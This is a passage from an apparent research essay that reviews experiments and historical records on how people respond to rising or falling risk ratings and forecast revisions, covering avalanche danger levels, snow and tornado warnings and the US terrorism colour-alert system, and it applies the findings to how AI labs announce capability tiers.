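In the fifth experiment, 210 Americans read about the risk of a moderate earthquake in invented cities. Over two weeks the risk in one city had risen from 20 to 35 per cent. In another it had stayed at 40, and in a third it had fallen from 60 to 45. The city with the rising risk was still the safest, and the one with the falling risk was still the most dangerous. One group saw all three cities, while three other groups saw one city each. They rated from 1 to 7 how concerned they would be if they lived in each city they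 saw, and guessed its next risk figure.

Most participants expected the trend to continue. Of those who saw only the rising city, 70 per cent expected a further rise, and of those who saw only the falling city, 75 per cent expected a further fall. The most common guess was another change of 15 points, matching the last one, which would put the rising city at 50 per cent and the falling one at 30, reversing their order. Even among participants who saw all three cities, about two thirds expected each of these trends to continue.

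Participants seemed to use the direction of change to predict the next figure but to make little use of it in deciding how worried to be. Those who saw all three cities were less concerned about the rising one than about either of the others, as its lower risk would justify. Those who saw only one city gave similar ratings of concern whichever city it was.

The evidence on concern is weaker than the evidence on predictions because the researchers deliberately gave the city with rising risk a figure 10 points lower than the city with falling risk. A trend effect on concern would have shown up only if it outweighed that gap. Among people who saw only one city, a modest trend effect could have cancelled out the difference in risk. Alternatively, 35 and 45 per cent on an unfamiliar scale may feel much the same when there is nothing to compare them with. Comparing two cities at 40 per cent, one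 after a rise and one after a fall, would have distinguished between these explanations.

### Judging a suspect and choosing a wine

Other experiments have found the trend effect in people's own judgements of things that are already settled. In 2010 Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert told participants about a criminal profiler who had revised the probability that a suspect was guilty. The profiler had raised or lowered it by 20 points, to either 40 or 60 per cent. Participants said they were more convinced of the suspect's guilt after an upward revision, and the direction mattered at least as much as whether the new figure was 40 or 60.

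The suspect either did it or didn't, and the participants were giving their own opinion, not predicting the profiler's next estimate. The explanation proposed in the 2015 paper is that they may nonetheless have been looking ahead. If the probability has just risen, further evidence may be about to raise it again, so people might as well adopt the higher estimate now. On this account, a mistaken expectation about the next forecast changes people's current judgment.

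Sam Maglio and Evan Polman tested a related idea in ten studies published in 2016. They thought that a probable event feels psychologically close, and that a rising probability makes it seem to approach. In one study, which Collins describes in *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making*, they stopped 76 people on a university campus. All read that scientists now saw a 30 per cent chance of climate change driving barn swallows to extinction by 2050. The original estimate had been 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. Participants then rated how close the extinction felt on a seven-point scale.

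People who read of an upward revision felt that extinction was 11 per cent closer than did those who read of no change, and 36 per cent closer than did those who read of a downward revision. If these are ratios of average scores, more than half of the gap between the upward and downward groups came from the downward revision making extinction feel further away. On a seven-point scale, a 36 per cent difference could be only about one point, such as 4.1 compared with 3. The estimates are rough because each group had only about 25 people, and feeling that an event is close isn't the same as thinking it likely.

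Maglio and Polman repeated the basic result with weather forecasts, the existence of alien life, male contraceptive pills and pillows supposed to improve sleep. In Chicago sports bars, a revised estimate of the local ice hockey team's chance of winning the Stanley Cup also affected how much alcohol bartenders expected to sell. A quirk of one questionnaire could hardly produce the same pattern in so many settings.

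Their best evidence for risk ratings comes from a farmers' market. The University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?* describes how shoppers chose between two free bottles of wine, a cheaper one with no risk of contamination and a more expensive one with a 15 per cent chance of being corked. Shoppers were more willing to take the expensive bottle if its risk had fallen from 20 per cent than if it had risen from 10 per cent.

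These shoppers were making a real choice for themselves, and the bottle in front of them was already either corked or sound. They also had the exact probability, so by the standards of the previous section they should normally have ignored the revision. But only a free bottle of wine was at stake, and people swayed by a revision in that case might look harder at the current figure if the decision mattered more.

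### Level 3 after level 4

People judged current avalanche danger in the opposite way. Hovem, Mannberg and Terum (2018), in *Do trends in forecasted avalanche danger affect our perception of the current*, questioned 63 people who work in places exposed to avalanches. Each considered one scenario in which the forecast danger rose from level 2 to level 3 and another in which it fell from level 4 to level 3. On average, they judged the danger higher after the fall. The amount of avalanche information given with the forecast made no difference.

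Their judgement was probably reasonable. A slope that has just come down to level 3 may well be near the top of that level, as in the worked example of the previous section. People who work among avalanches also know that the new snow and weak layers that led to yesterday's level 4 are mostly still there. So the result shows that people take account of the earlier level, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

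As in the ranking of mountains, each person answered questions about both scenarios, so the contrast may have been more obvious to them than to someone reading one morning's forecast. Unlike the students, though, these participants judged the danger itself and could have given both scenarios the same answer.

In *Trend effects on perceived avalanche hazard*, the same research group (Mannberg and Terum, 2021) later reported three experiments on present and future danger, with people from three populations that national avalanche services try to reach. In all three experiments, participants judged the present danger to be higher after a fall and lower after a rise, as the workers had in 2018. But when they judged future danger, they expected the last change to continue. Both effects shrank when the researchers added a scale showing the exact level of danger, but they remained significant on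 most measures.

UiT's page *Jens Andreas Terum* lists a paper by Terum, Mannberg and Hovem under the same title, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2022. Hovem was also an author on the 2018 experiment, so it may be one of the three. It would be unsafe to count them as four separate confirmations, and all of them come from one small group of researchers.

The two effects are compatible. Someone who reads that the danger has fallen from level 4 to level 3 can think that today is worse than a typical level 3 day and that tomorrow will be better. If the danger has instead risen from level 2, the same person can think that today is milder than usual for level 3 and that conditions will get worse. A skier who reasons this way might treat a newly raised level 3 as the last good chance to go out.

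How well this reasoning works depends on the hazard. In the worked example without drift, people who reason this way would be right about the present but wrong about the next rating. But new snow often settles in the days after a storm, so an experienced skier who expects avalanche danger to fall from level 3 to level 2 may be relying on that knowledge rather than a general belief in trends. It is harder to think of a similar reason to expect every rise to continue.

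### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what people had to judge, whose reaction they were describing, and whether they saw a tier or an exact figure. In the table, "trend" means that an upward move raised expectations or concern, and "averaging" means that an earlier, more serious rating raised them.

| Experiment | What people judged | What they saw | Whose view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
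| Climate and grain | The next forecast | Exact figure | Their own | Trend |
| Earthquakes | The next forecast | Exact figure | Their own | Trend |
| Earthquakes | Concern | Exact figure | Their own, imagined | No clear effect |
| Landslides | Worry | Colour tier | Other people's | Trend |
| Landslides | Surprise at a landslide | Colour tier | Their own | No clear direction |
| Criminal suspect | Guilt | Exact figure | Their own | Trend |
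| Wine | Which bottle to take | Exact figure | Their own | Trend |
| Avalanches | Future danger | Danger level | Their own | Trend |
| Avalanches | Present danger | Danger level | Their own | Averaging |

The results conflict much less once questions about the future are separated from questions about the present. Whenever the researchers asked about the next forecast or future danger, they found a trend effect among students, online participants and avalanche forecast users. Mannberg and Terum found both patterns within the same experiments, which is much better evidence than a comparison between experiments that differ in many other ways. The earthquake experiment also fits, since the direction of change affected predictions far more clearly than it affected concern.

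But this can't be the whole explanation, because people also judged a suspect's guilt and the state of a bottle of wine in the direction of the trend, and both are facts about the present. Worry about landslides is harder to classify. People below a mountain rated yellow may be worried about the slope today or about what the geologists will announce in two weeks. If the students were thinking about the announcement, their ranking was a prediction of the next rating.

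The difference between other people's worry and one's own judgement may explain the landslide result, since the students showed no preference when describing their own surprise. It doesn't explain the results for the suspect or the wine, where people gave their own views and still followed the trend. So the 67.6 per cent is good evidence that people expect an upward move to alarm the public, but much weaker evidence that it makes them think the danger itself is greater.

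The conflict may be partly due to expertise, since students ranked the landslide risks and exposed workers judged the avalanches. Workers know that hazards linger, and they have seen many ratings go up and come down again. This experience may explain why Mannberg and Terum's avalanche users averaged when they judged the present, but it did not remove the trend effect, because they extrapolated like everyone else when they judged the future. Testing this explanation would require asking students and workers the same question about the same hazard, which these experiments did not do.

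Another difference, perhaps the most important for risk tiers, is between a tier and an exact figure. The suspect and the wine came with precise probabilities, so the earlier figure added no information about the current risk, and people could only read a trend into the change. A danger level covers a range, and the earlier level is a clue to where the risk lies within it. That would explain why people averaged over avalanche levels but not over probabilities, and why the averaging shrank when Mannberg and Terum's participants could see the exact level.

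It didn't disappear, however. Some participants may have doubted that anyone can measure avalanche danger so exactly, or reasoned that yesterday's snow was still on the slope. Others may just have kept their estimates close to the earlier number. The trend participants expected in future danger also shrank, and the width of the tiers doesn't obviously explain that. An exact scale may give people better information than the change does, whatever they are judging.

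People may also misjudge how much danger a tier covers. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked Scottish forecast users and professional forecasters to estimate the probability of triggering an avalanche at different danger levels. The estimates varied widely. Both groups tended to overestimate the probability, and both underestimated how steeply the danger increases from one level to the next.

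This suggests that people who average may not do it enough. Suppose the danger quadruples with each level. In the earlier worked example without drift, ratings that had just fallen into a tier were on average five sixths of the way up it, and ratings that had just risen into it were one sixth of the way up. A slope at the first point would be about 2.5 times as dangerous as a slope at the second. Someone who believed that the danger only doubles with each level would estimate about 1.6 times. The factor of four is only an illustration, but people would underestimate the difference on any scale that is steeper than they think.

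The experiments support a fairly confident prediction that most people who read that a lab has moved from High to Critical will expect things to get worse. They may be right about the lab's future models, since AI capabilities have been rising anyway. It is less clear how dangerous readers will think the new model is today. They might average, as the avalanche users did, or follow the trend, as the wine shoppers did. AI labs usually publish a tier and no probability, which favours averaging. But snow stays on a slope from one day to the next, while a new model doesn't inherit its predecessor's danger, and most readers of AI ratings have no experience of the hazard. Both differences count against averaging.

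Later avalanche research has done little to settle these questions. In *Keeping pace with human factors in avalanche decision-making*, Hetland, Myksvoll and colleagues (2026) found 35 new studies published between January 2023 and May 2026, and classed none of them as mainly about biases. Three fall under risk communication, where the group's original review had put the 2022 trend paper, so one of them could still be a replication of it. Hetland and colleagues call for designs that can identify causes and for a closer link to behaviour. Except where shoppers chose wine, the experiments on revised risks described here mostly measured what people said about a change, so they give little idea of whether a change would keep a skier at home.

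## Experiments on trust in forecasters who revise

An issuer that expects to lose credibility by changing a rating has a reason to leave an outdated one in place. Weather forecasters sometimes delay revisions for this reason. They warned of historic, destructive winds in western Washington State on Saturday, October 15, 2016. By late Friday an extreme storm looked less likely, but they did not immediately lower the public forecast. The storm shrank and moved further offshore, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) gives this as an example of forecasters endangering the public's trust by trying to preserve it.

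### When the event happens anyway

In the last of their 2018 studies, Hohle and Teigen asked what people think of a forecaster who has revised a probability. If the event happened, participants judged a forecast lowered from 50 to 40 per cent to be less accurate than a single forecast of 40 per cent.

The usual way of scoring forecasts doesn't support this judgement. It squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so when an event happens, a forecast of 40 per cent has an error of 0.36 and one of 50 per cent an error of 0.25. The two forecasters tie if only the latest forecast counts, but if both forecasts count, the one who started at 50 per cent does better, with an average error of about 0.31. Participants presumably disliked the move in the wrong direction, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sometimes gets misleading evidence and has to move that way.

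A lab that lowered a model from Critical to High shortly before someone used it in a major attack would therefore probably look worse than a lab that had rated the same model High all along.

### Narrower and wider ranges

In *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle showed people two forecasts by a fictional climate scientist, dated 2001 and 2014. Each forecast gave a range, such as 1.4 to 3.1°C of warming by 2100. People trusted the scientist more if the second range was narrower than the first. The same range seemed more trustworthy when it followed a wider one than when it followed a narrower one.

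A second experiment only partly confirmed this. People again saw a narrowing range as a sign that forecasts were improving, but they did not trust the scientist more for it. Trust seemed to fall when the scientist widened the range by lowering the bottom, but not when the scientist raised the top, perhaps because people took a higher top as a warning of greater risk. This difference is only suggestive, because it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

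People tend to see narrowing a forecast range as a sign of skill, but it isn't always one, since new evidence can reveal that a forecaster was too confident. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) found in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals may be more likely* that people see wide ranges as less certain, even though a wide range is more likely to contain the true value.

### Two forecasts of Wednesday's snow

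Burgeno and Joslyn tested the forecasters' worry in three experiments with 683 students. The students advised schools whether to close on a Wednesday. Schools were supposed to close if six or more inches of snow fell. Each week, students saw a forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday, gave their advice, and then learned how much snow had fallen. In the main trials, half the forecasts changed between Monday and Tuesday, and half of Tuesday's forecasts proved wrong. Students rated their trust in each week's forecasts on a six-point scale.

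| Experiment | Students | Average loss of trust if the forecast changed | Average loss of trust if Tuesday's forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 363 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Second | 162 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Third | 158 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters should not sacrifice accuracy for consistency, but their third experiment, which is the closest to a change of tier, supports this least. In the first two experiments, every error crossed the six-inch threshold at which the right advice changed, but only half of the changes in forecast did. In the third, every change in forecast crossed it too, as every change of tier crosses a threshold. In that experiment, a forecast that changed and proved right scored 3.21 for trust, while one that stayed the same and proved wrong scored 3.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

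The averages from the third experiment also suggest that forecasters have some reason to be reluctant to revise. Suppose a forecaster has published one figure and now has evidence for another, and one of the two will prove right. Switching earns an average trust rating of 3.21 if the new figure is right and 2.89 if the old one is. Keeping the old figure earns 3.11 if the new figure is right and 3.70 if the old one is. Switching therefore earns more trust on average only if the new figure has at least an 89 per cent chance of being right.

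A forecaster who withheld updates to preserve trust would hide a lot of good evidence from people who needed it, and trust is worth having mainly because it leads people to act on good forecasts. The students also never found out that a forecaster had withheld an update, which would probably have reduced their trust far more than a change did. They saw several weeks of forecasts in a row from the same named provider, but their trust in providers that kept changing their forecasts didn't steadily decline, except once, early in the first experiment. They seem to have lost trust in the changed forecast rather than in the provider.

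Students also apparently took a change in the forecast as a sign of uncertainty and became more cautious. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was for four inches, they advised closing 23 per cent of the time if Monday's forecast had been different, but only 9 per cent of the time if it had been the same. But in the third experiment, few estimates continued the trend. Only 4 per cent of those made after a rise were above Tuesday's figure, and only 8 per cent of those made after a fall were below it. People who expect the next forecast to continue a trend may not expect the actual snowfall to continue it.

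### Whether stating the uncertainty helps

Half the students in the first experiment also saw a probability of six or more inches of snow. Seeing it made no significant difference to their trust, but the probabilities were uninformative, because that much snow fell half the time whether the stated chance was 30 or 60 per cent.

Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, ran another experiment with 398 students, using forecasts based on those for a storm in February 2017. This time the probabilities were roughly calibrated. Students who saw them trusted the forecasts a little more, with an average rating of 3.99 out of 6 compared with 3.82, and made better decisions about closing schools. The probabilities also reduced the loss of trust when a forecast proved wrong.

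Trust was slightly higher when the forecast had changed, which surprised the researchers. The odds of a lower trust rating fell by about 7 per cent for each inch of difference between the two forecasts and rose by 15 per cent for each inch of error in the second. A change raised trust more among students who saw probabilities.

Most of the changes in this experiment were upward, and in 72 per cent of the upward cases even more snow fell than the second forecast had predicted, so the forecaster had usually moved in the right direction. Only 31 per cent of the changes crossed the six-inch line. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that both facts may help explain the result, and that changes may also make a forecaster seem more honest about uncertainty. An issuer that withdraws a high rating can't count on the same reception, because its change is downward and crosses a threshold.

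### Crying wolf

A withdrawn warning may also affect how people respond to the next one. According to the "cry wolf" theory, each false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next warning, until they ignore one that matters. People have reason to discount warnings somewhat when most prove false, but a warning that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the theory in the laboratory. Students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent. For some students, the computer recommended salting at 10 per cent instead.

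PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that students followed a computer's advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions when the computer was more cautious. The effect was moderate. The more cautious computer recommended salt 56 times instead of 45, and 38 of its recommendations were false alarms instead of 29, so the proportion of false alarms rose only from 64 to 68 per cent.

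The cautious computer recommended salt on almost all of the experiment's 60 nights, so students could learn very little from its advice. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that four percentage points of false alarms do great damage. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice significantly increased compliance, but making the computer less cautious than the sensible policy did not.

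*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar advantage for probabilities in an experimental game. Stating the probability persuaded more people to take precautions than a flat recommendation did, because a recommendation's false certainty made it more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Forecasts that combined the two kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecaster used probabilities to reach a recommendation was a poor substitute for giving the probabilities themselves.

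### Tornado warnings that came to nothing

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with a higher proportion of false alarms were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. They estimated that a proportion ten percentage points higher cuts the odds of taking some protective action by about 18 per cent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39 per cent.

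Those effects are large, but the evidence for them is weaker than you would expect from the number of interviews. Everyone in a county was assigned the same false-alarm rate, so the study was in effect comparing 17 counties, which differed in many other ways. Only 11 per cent of the households the researchers tried to reach took part. It is also unclear how false alarms could have changed people's behaviour, because people didn't seem to notice them. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and these ratings predicted neither the actual rate nor what people did. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the results.

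Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, provide separate evidence that doesn't depend on people's memories. In American records from 1986 to 2004, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for other differences. Those areas might still have had more casualties for reasons the records don't capture.

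The main evidence against a strong effect comes from *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people across the south-eastern United States. Neither the proportion of false alarms in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether the person had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to have taken it, the opposite of what the cry-wolf theory predicts.

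This survey was larger and covered far more counties, so it probably deserves more weight than the telephone study. But the proportion of false alarms was high almost everywhere, averaging 87 or 88 per cent, and about three in ten participants lived where every recent tornado warning had been false. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether people would respond better if most warnings were right. Overall, a modest cry-wolf effect seems likely, and nothing here suggests that one or two false alarms would ruin an issuer's credibility.

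### Rating early or waiting

A lab that suspects a model has crossed a threshold can announce the higher tier now, as a precaution, or wait for conclusive tests. The snow experiments suggest roughly how much trust a lab might lose by acting early. In the earlier example, the model has a 12 per cent chance of meeting the threshold. If the final rating is correct either way, a lab that acts early will probably have to change its rating, while a lab that waits probably won't. In the third experiment, correct forecasts scored 3.70 if they hadn't changed and 3.21 if they had. On those figures, the lab that acts early would average 3.27 and the lab that waits 3.64.

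A loss of trust of about 0.4 points on a six-point scale is small compared with the benefit of early warning of a severe danger. The loss might be smaller for a precautionary rating, because the lab isn't claiming that the model meets the threshold. If a lab says that a model is "High and possibly Critical", conclusive tests will narrow the range whatever the result, and people may see that as progress. They are more likely to see a reversal if the lab just says "Critical" and later says "High".

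The damage to trust could grow with repetition, however. A lab that gave many such ratings would eventually withdraw nearly nine in ten of them, a worse record than that of American tornado warnings. People would also disagree about which ones to count as false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked interviewees to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, but 35 per cent described a warning with no good basis. *False alarms and close calls* criticises official scoring for ignoring the difference between a near miss and a warning about nothing. A model that almost met a threshold is a near miss, and a lab can show this by publishing the test results. Some people may also count a correct capability rating as a false alarm if no attack follows, as they might with a terrorism alert.

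Waiting can damage trust too. Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and others that found missed tornadoes, like false alarms, reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's willingness to respond to future warnings. A late rating also leaves less time to act on it. *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2025) describes a professional deciding whether to cancel a meeting because of a flood forecast. Cancelling early makes it easier to reschedule, but the forecast is more likely to be wrong. Security teams face the same choice when a lab says that a model might be Critical. Some can begin cheap repairs at once and leave expensive ones until the tests are finished, but only if the lab shares its suspicion.

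A lab may risk its credibility most when it withdraws a precautionary rating. If an attack followed, the public would probably judge the lab at least as harshly as participants judged the forecaster who went from 50 to 40 per cent. A lab that cares about its reputation therefore has reason to require stronger evidence to withdraw a precautionary rating than to issue one.

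## The record of terrorism threat levels

From March 2002 until 2011, the US government published its rating of the danger of terrorism through the Homeland Security Advisory System, which had five colour-coded tiers: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Journalists and pollsters followed its changes closely, leaving some record of how a whole country reacted to real changes in tier. Those reactions are hard to separate from reactions to other news, because a change often coincided with a war, an attack abroad or an election.

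### Eight upward moves

The system began at yellow. The government then announced eight upward moves, five for the whole country and three for particular industries.

| Raised to orange | Lowered to yellow | Days | Where it applied | Main reason officials gave for lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | 24 September 2002 | 14 | Whole country | The 11 September anniversary had passed |
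| 7 February 2003 | 27 February 2003 | 20 | Whole country | The end of the Hajj had passed, and the intelligence had changed |
| 17 March 2003 | 16 April 2003 | 30 | Whole country | A review of intelligence |
| 20 May 2003 | 30 May 2003 | 10 | Whole country | Fewer signs of an attack |
| 21 December 2003 | 9 January 2004 | 19 | Whole country | The holidays had passed |
| 1 August 2004 | 10 November 2004 | 101 | Finance in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington | Permanent new protection |
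| 7 July 2005 | 12 August 2005 | 36 | Public transport | Long-term security measures |
| 10 August 2006 | Still orange in November 2010 | – | Commercial flights | – |

The government never used green or blue, and used red only for flights from Britain, for three days in August 2006, so in practice the scale had two tiers, yellow and orange. Orange nearly always meant that the level had risen from yellow, so nobody could compare reactions to the same tier reached from above and from below, as the landslide and avalanche experiments did. The exception was on 13 August 2006, when the level for flights from Britain fell from red to orange, three days after the level for other flights rose from yellow to orange. A poll of both groups of passengers would have repeated those experiments in real life, but the polls on alerts described below all date from earlier years.

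Anyone who took a rise in the threat level as the first of several would have been wrong all eight times. This is weak evidence against expecting trends in general, because officials had their own reasons to avoid red. *Color Bind* (2007), by the political scientists Jacob Shapiro and Dara Kay Cohen, reports that one official told the press that going to red would mean shutting public facilities and could create a panic.

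The reasons for lowering the level also varied. In 2002 and 2003 officials mostly said that a dangerous date had passed or that the intelligence had become less alarming. In November 2004 and August 2005 they pointed to better security, which reduces the remaining risk even if terrorists are as keen to attack as before. In those two cases officials had raised the level to reflect the threat but lowered it to reflect the risk that remained after protection, and someone who saw only the colours couldn't tell that the basis for the rating had changed.

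### Five minutes up, ninety seconds down

Nacos, Bloch-Elkon and Shapiro (2007), in *Post-9/11 Terrorism Threats, News Coverage, and Public Perceptions in the United States*, measured how the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC covered changes in the terrorism threat level. They collected 373 news items about terrorist threats from October 2001 to December 2004 and noted where each came in the broadcast and how long it lasted.

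| | Level raised | Level lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the national level | 18 | 15 |
| Average length of those reports | 5 min 20 s | 1 min 34 s |
| Average length of reports on local levels | 2 min 56 s | 20 s |
| Share that led the broadcast, national and local | 100% | 13% |

The networks reported decreases in the threat level almost as often as increases, but they gave national decreases about a quarter as much airtime as national increases, roughly 24 minutes in total compared with 96. In May 2003, CBS gave 642 words to the move to orange and 43 to the return to yellow ten days later. ABC gave them 734 and 25, and NBC didn't mention the return. The sample covers only about six moves in each direction, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

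Some imbalance in coverage makes sense, because a viewer who misses a rise may fail to take a precaution, while missing a fall only prolongs unnecessary worry. But the imbalance could also strengthen the trend effect, since viewers who remembered only the top stories would have heard about every rise and hardly any of the falls. In Hohle and Teigen's experiments, the effect disappeared when people knew of an earlier move in the opposite direction.

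### A week of extra concern

The best evidence on how alerts affected the public comes from surveys that happened to be under way when the government issued an alert. *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election* (Davis and Silver, 2004) used national surveys and a Michigan survey series to compare people interviewed up to the day of an alert with people interviewed in the following six days. Interviewers asked how concerned people were that the United States would suffer another terrorist attack in the next three months.

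Concern rose after five of the six alerts that could be studied. The share of people who were somewhat or very concerned rose by an average of five percentage points, excluding March 2003, when the United States was about to invade Iraq. It was back to its earlier level by the seventh day.

National orange alerts lasted at least ten days, so most of the extra concern had probably faded before the level came down. If so, the thin coverage of downward moves left fewer people needlessly anxious than one might expect, and polls taken around those moves would have had trouble detecting any effect.

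In Davis and Silver's data, the alert with no rise in concern appears to have been the one of February 2003. This is odd, because Americans rushed to buy duct tape and plastic sheeting that month to seal their windows. Nacos and colleagues also report that the share of Americans very worried that an attack would happen soon rose from 18 per cent in January to 34 per cent in February. Davis and Silver can't explain their result, except that they had few interviews for some alerts, which makes their average more reliable than their figure for any single alert.

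One of the warnings studied involved no change of tier. On 26 May 2004 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, told a press conference that al-Qaeda was almost ready to attack, but the level stayed at yellow. Concern then rose more than it had after most of the orange alerts. An alarming message from a senior official can evidently worry people even when the level stays the same, so it is doubtful that the change of tier caused the worry on the other occasions.

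Nacos and colleagues found stronger associations over a longer period. In months when officials issued more warnings and raised the threat level more often, more people thought an attack very likely within a few months, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). But warnings and fears both declined in the years after September 2001, and two things that decline together will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Some short-term peaks also coincided, which is better evidence, but not enough to show that the warnings caused the fear.

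### Did alerts help the president?

Many Americans suspected that the Bush administration issued terror warnings to win support. The sociologist Robb Willer tested whether the warnings had that effect in *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004). According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004), Willer compared warnings reported in the *Washington Post* between 1 February 2001 and 9 May 2004 with Gallup's polls. President Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning.

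According to the blog The Raw Prawn (2004), Willer's statistical model allowed for the results of the previous four polls, the 11 September attacks, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the capture of Saddam Hussein and the Abu Ghraib photographs. Warnings issued more than a week before a poll made no significant difference. Approval of Bush's handling of the economy also seemed to rise after warnings, but the result fell short of the usual standard for significance.

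Most of these warnings can't have been changes of tier, because Willer's period begins 13 months before the colour system existed and contains only five upward moves. Shapiro and Cohen report that Bush's approval rose by an average of 3 points after upward moves. But one of the five came on 17 March 2003, the day Bush gave Saddam Hussein a final ultimatum. A 15-point jump after that move and no change after the other four would also have produced an average of 3.

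Davis and Silver found a pattern of this kind, with approval rising distinctly after the ultimatum but not after the other alerts in their surveys. They also found that the link between fear and support had reversed. Shortly after the 2001 attacks, 93 per cent of Americans who were very concerned about terrorism approved of Bush's performance, compared with 76 per cent of those who were not concerned at all. In Michigan in the spring of 2004, the figures were 29 and 59 per cent. The two surveys asked about approval differently, but that can't explain the reversal. By then, making people more afraid was unlikely to help Bush much.

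Willer later tested the idea with Adams in a 2008 experiment, reported in *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates*. They asked 1,282 Americans to rate the importance of some news articles. About half, chosen at random, also saw a report that al-Qaeda was planning a massive attack on the United States. These participants gave homeland security a higher priority, but their approval of Bush was almost the same as that of the other participants (2.69 compared with 2.73 on a six-point scale). Among political moderates, the report cut support for John McCain, the candidate of Bush's party, from 28 to 17 per cent.

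The result for moderates comes from a subgroup, so it needs more caution than the main one. The main result doesn't refute the 2004 study, because Bush was so unpopular by 2008 that few people may have been left to persuade. Willer and Adams suggest that threats help leaders whose foreign policy is popular and hurt those whose policy isn't. This explanation fits the reversal that Davis and Silver found, but it was proposed after the fact. A small and brief gain for Bush in the early years is plausible, but it is unlikely that alerts reliably raised his ratings.

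### Why polls cannot isolate the change of level

The government raised the level in response to events that the public usually heard about too. The alert of July 2005 came on the day of the London bombings, and the alert of May 2003 followed bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco. If people became more worried on those days, they could have been reacting to the bombings, the intelligence that officials described, the news coverage or the new colour. Davis and Silver compared interviews from just before and just after an alert, which rules out slow changes in opinion but not the effects of other events in the same few days.

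The causation may also run the other way. Whitaker (2012), in *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals*, found that warnings in the two and a half years after the 2001 attacks tended to come when Bush's approval was low. A rating that is unusually low for temporary reasons tends to recover anyway, so some of the rise after a warning might have happened without one. Willer allowed for earlier polls, which should remove part of this problem. In Whitaker's experiments, people's reactions to news of terrorist threats were unrelated to their approval of the president.

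Researchers could compare places where similar events did and did not lead to a change of level. After the London bombings, the United States raised its level for public transport, while Australia left its level unchanged. Polls in both countries might have shown whether the American alert added to the fear caused by the attack. But Americans and Australians may have differed in how threatened they felt by the attack itself. Only assigning threat levels at random could remove such differences, and no government will do that.

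### How the colours lost credibility

Shapiro and Cohen argue that an alert has to persuade people to take costly precautions. The US government couldn't order states, cities and companies to take them, so it had to give them convincing details or earn enough trust that they would act without details. Shapiro and Cohen conclude that the colour-coded alert system neither provided those details nor earned that trust.

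The government published no clear criteria for the levels. Its definition of risk combined how likely an attack was with how severe it would be. The American Psychological Association objected and suggested separating the two, so that yellow might mean, for example, a low probability of a very severe attack. The notice accompanying the May 2003 alert listed possible targets including nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, bridges, tunnels and banks, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. In a survey for a congressional advisory panel, 60 to 80 per cent of state and local organisations wanted to know more about the type, place or time of the threat.

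The Congressional Research Service (2005) also listed vague warnings, a lack of specific protective measures and the cost of changing the level among the system's problems. Shapiro and Cohen cite polls from around 2003 in which nearly three quarters of people could name the current level, but only 57 per cent thought the system provided useful information and only 9 per cent had changed their daily routine because of an alert.

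Local officials had to pay for each alert, and they became less responsive. Phoenix put its police on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert but took less drastic steps for later ones. Utah raised its own level the first time and then left it at yellow. Public concern did not decline in the same way, since two of the later warnings that Davis and Silver studied had the largest effects. People who have to pay for repeated alerts may tire of them well before the rest of the public stops being alarmed.

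These alerts also gave people little chance to learn whether the system worked. The snow forecasts in the earlier experiments proved right or wrong within days, but when no attack follows a terrorism alert, the alert may have been mistaken or may have deterred the attackers. According to Shapiro and Cohen, none of the eight alerts ended because of an arrest or a foiled plot, so the public rarely saw evidence that a threat had been real.

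People suspected that the government changed the level for political reasons. The clearest case of a change unrelated to the threat was the reduction from orange to yellow in February 2003. Officials said they were lowering the level because the Hajj had ended and the intelligence had changed. According to Shapiro and Cohen, the administration actually wanted to be able to raise the level when the Iraq war began without going to red. The level returned to orange 18 days later. Anyone who took the move to yellow as a sign of safety had misunderstood the reason for it.

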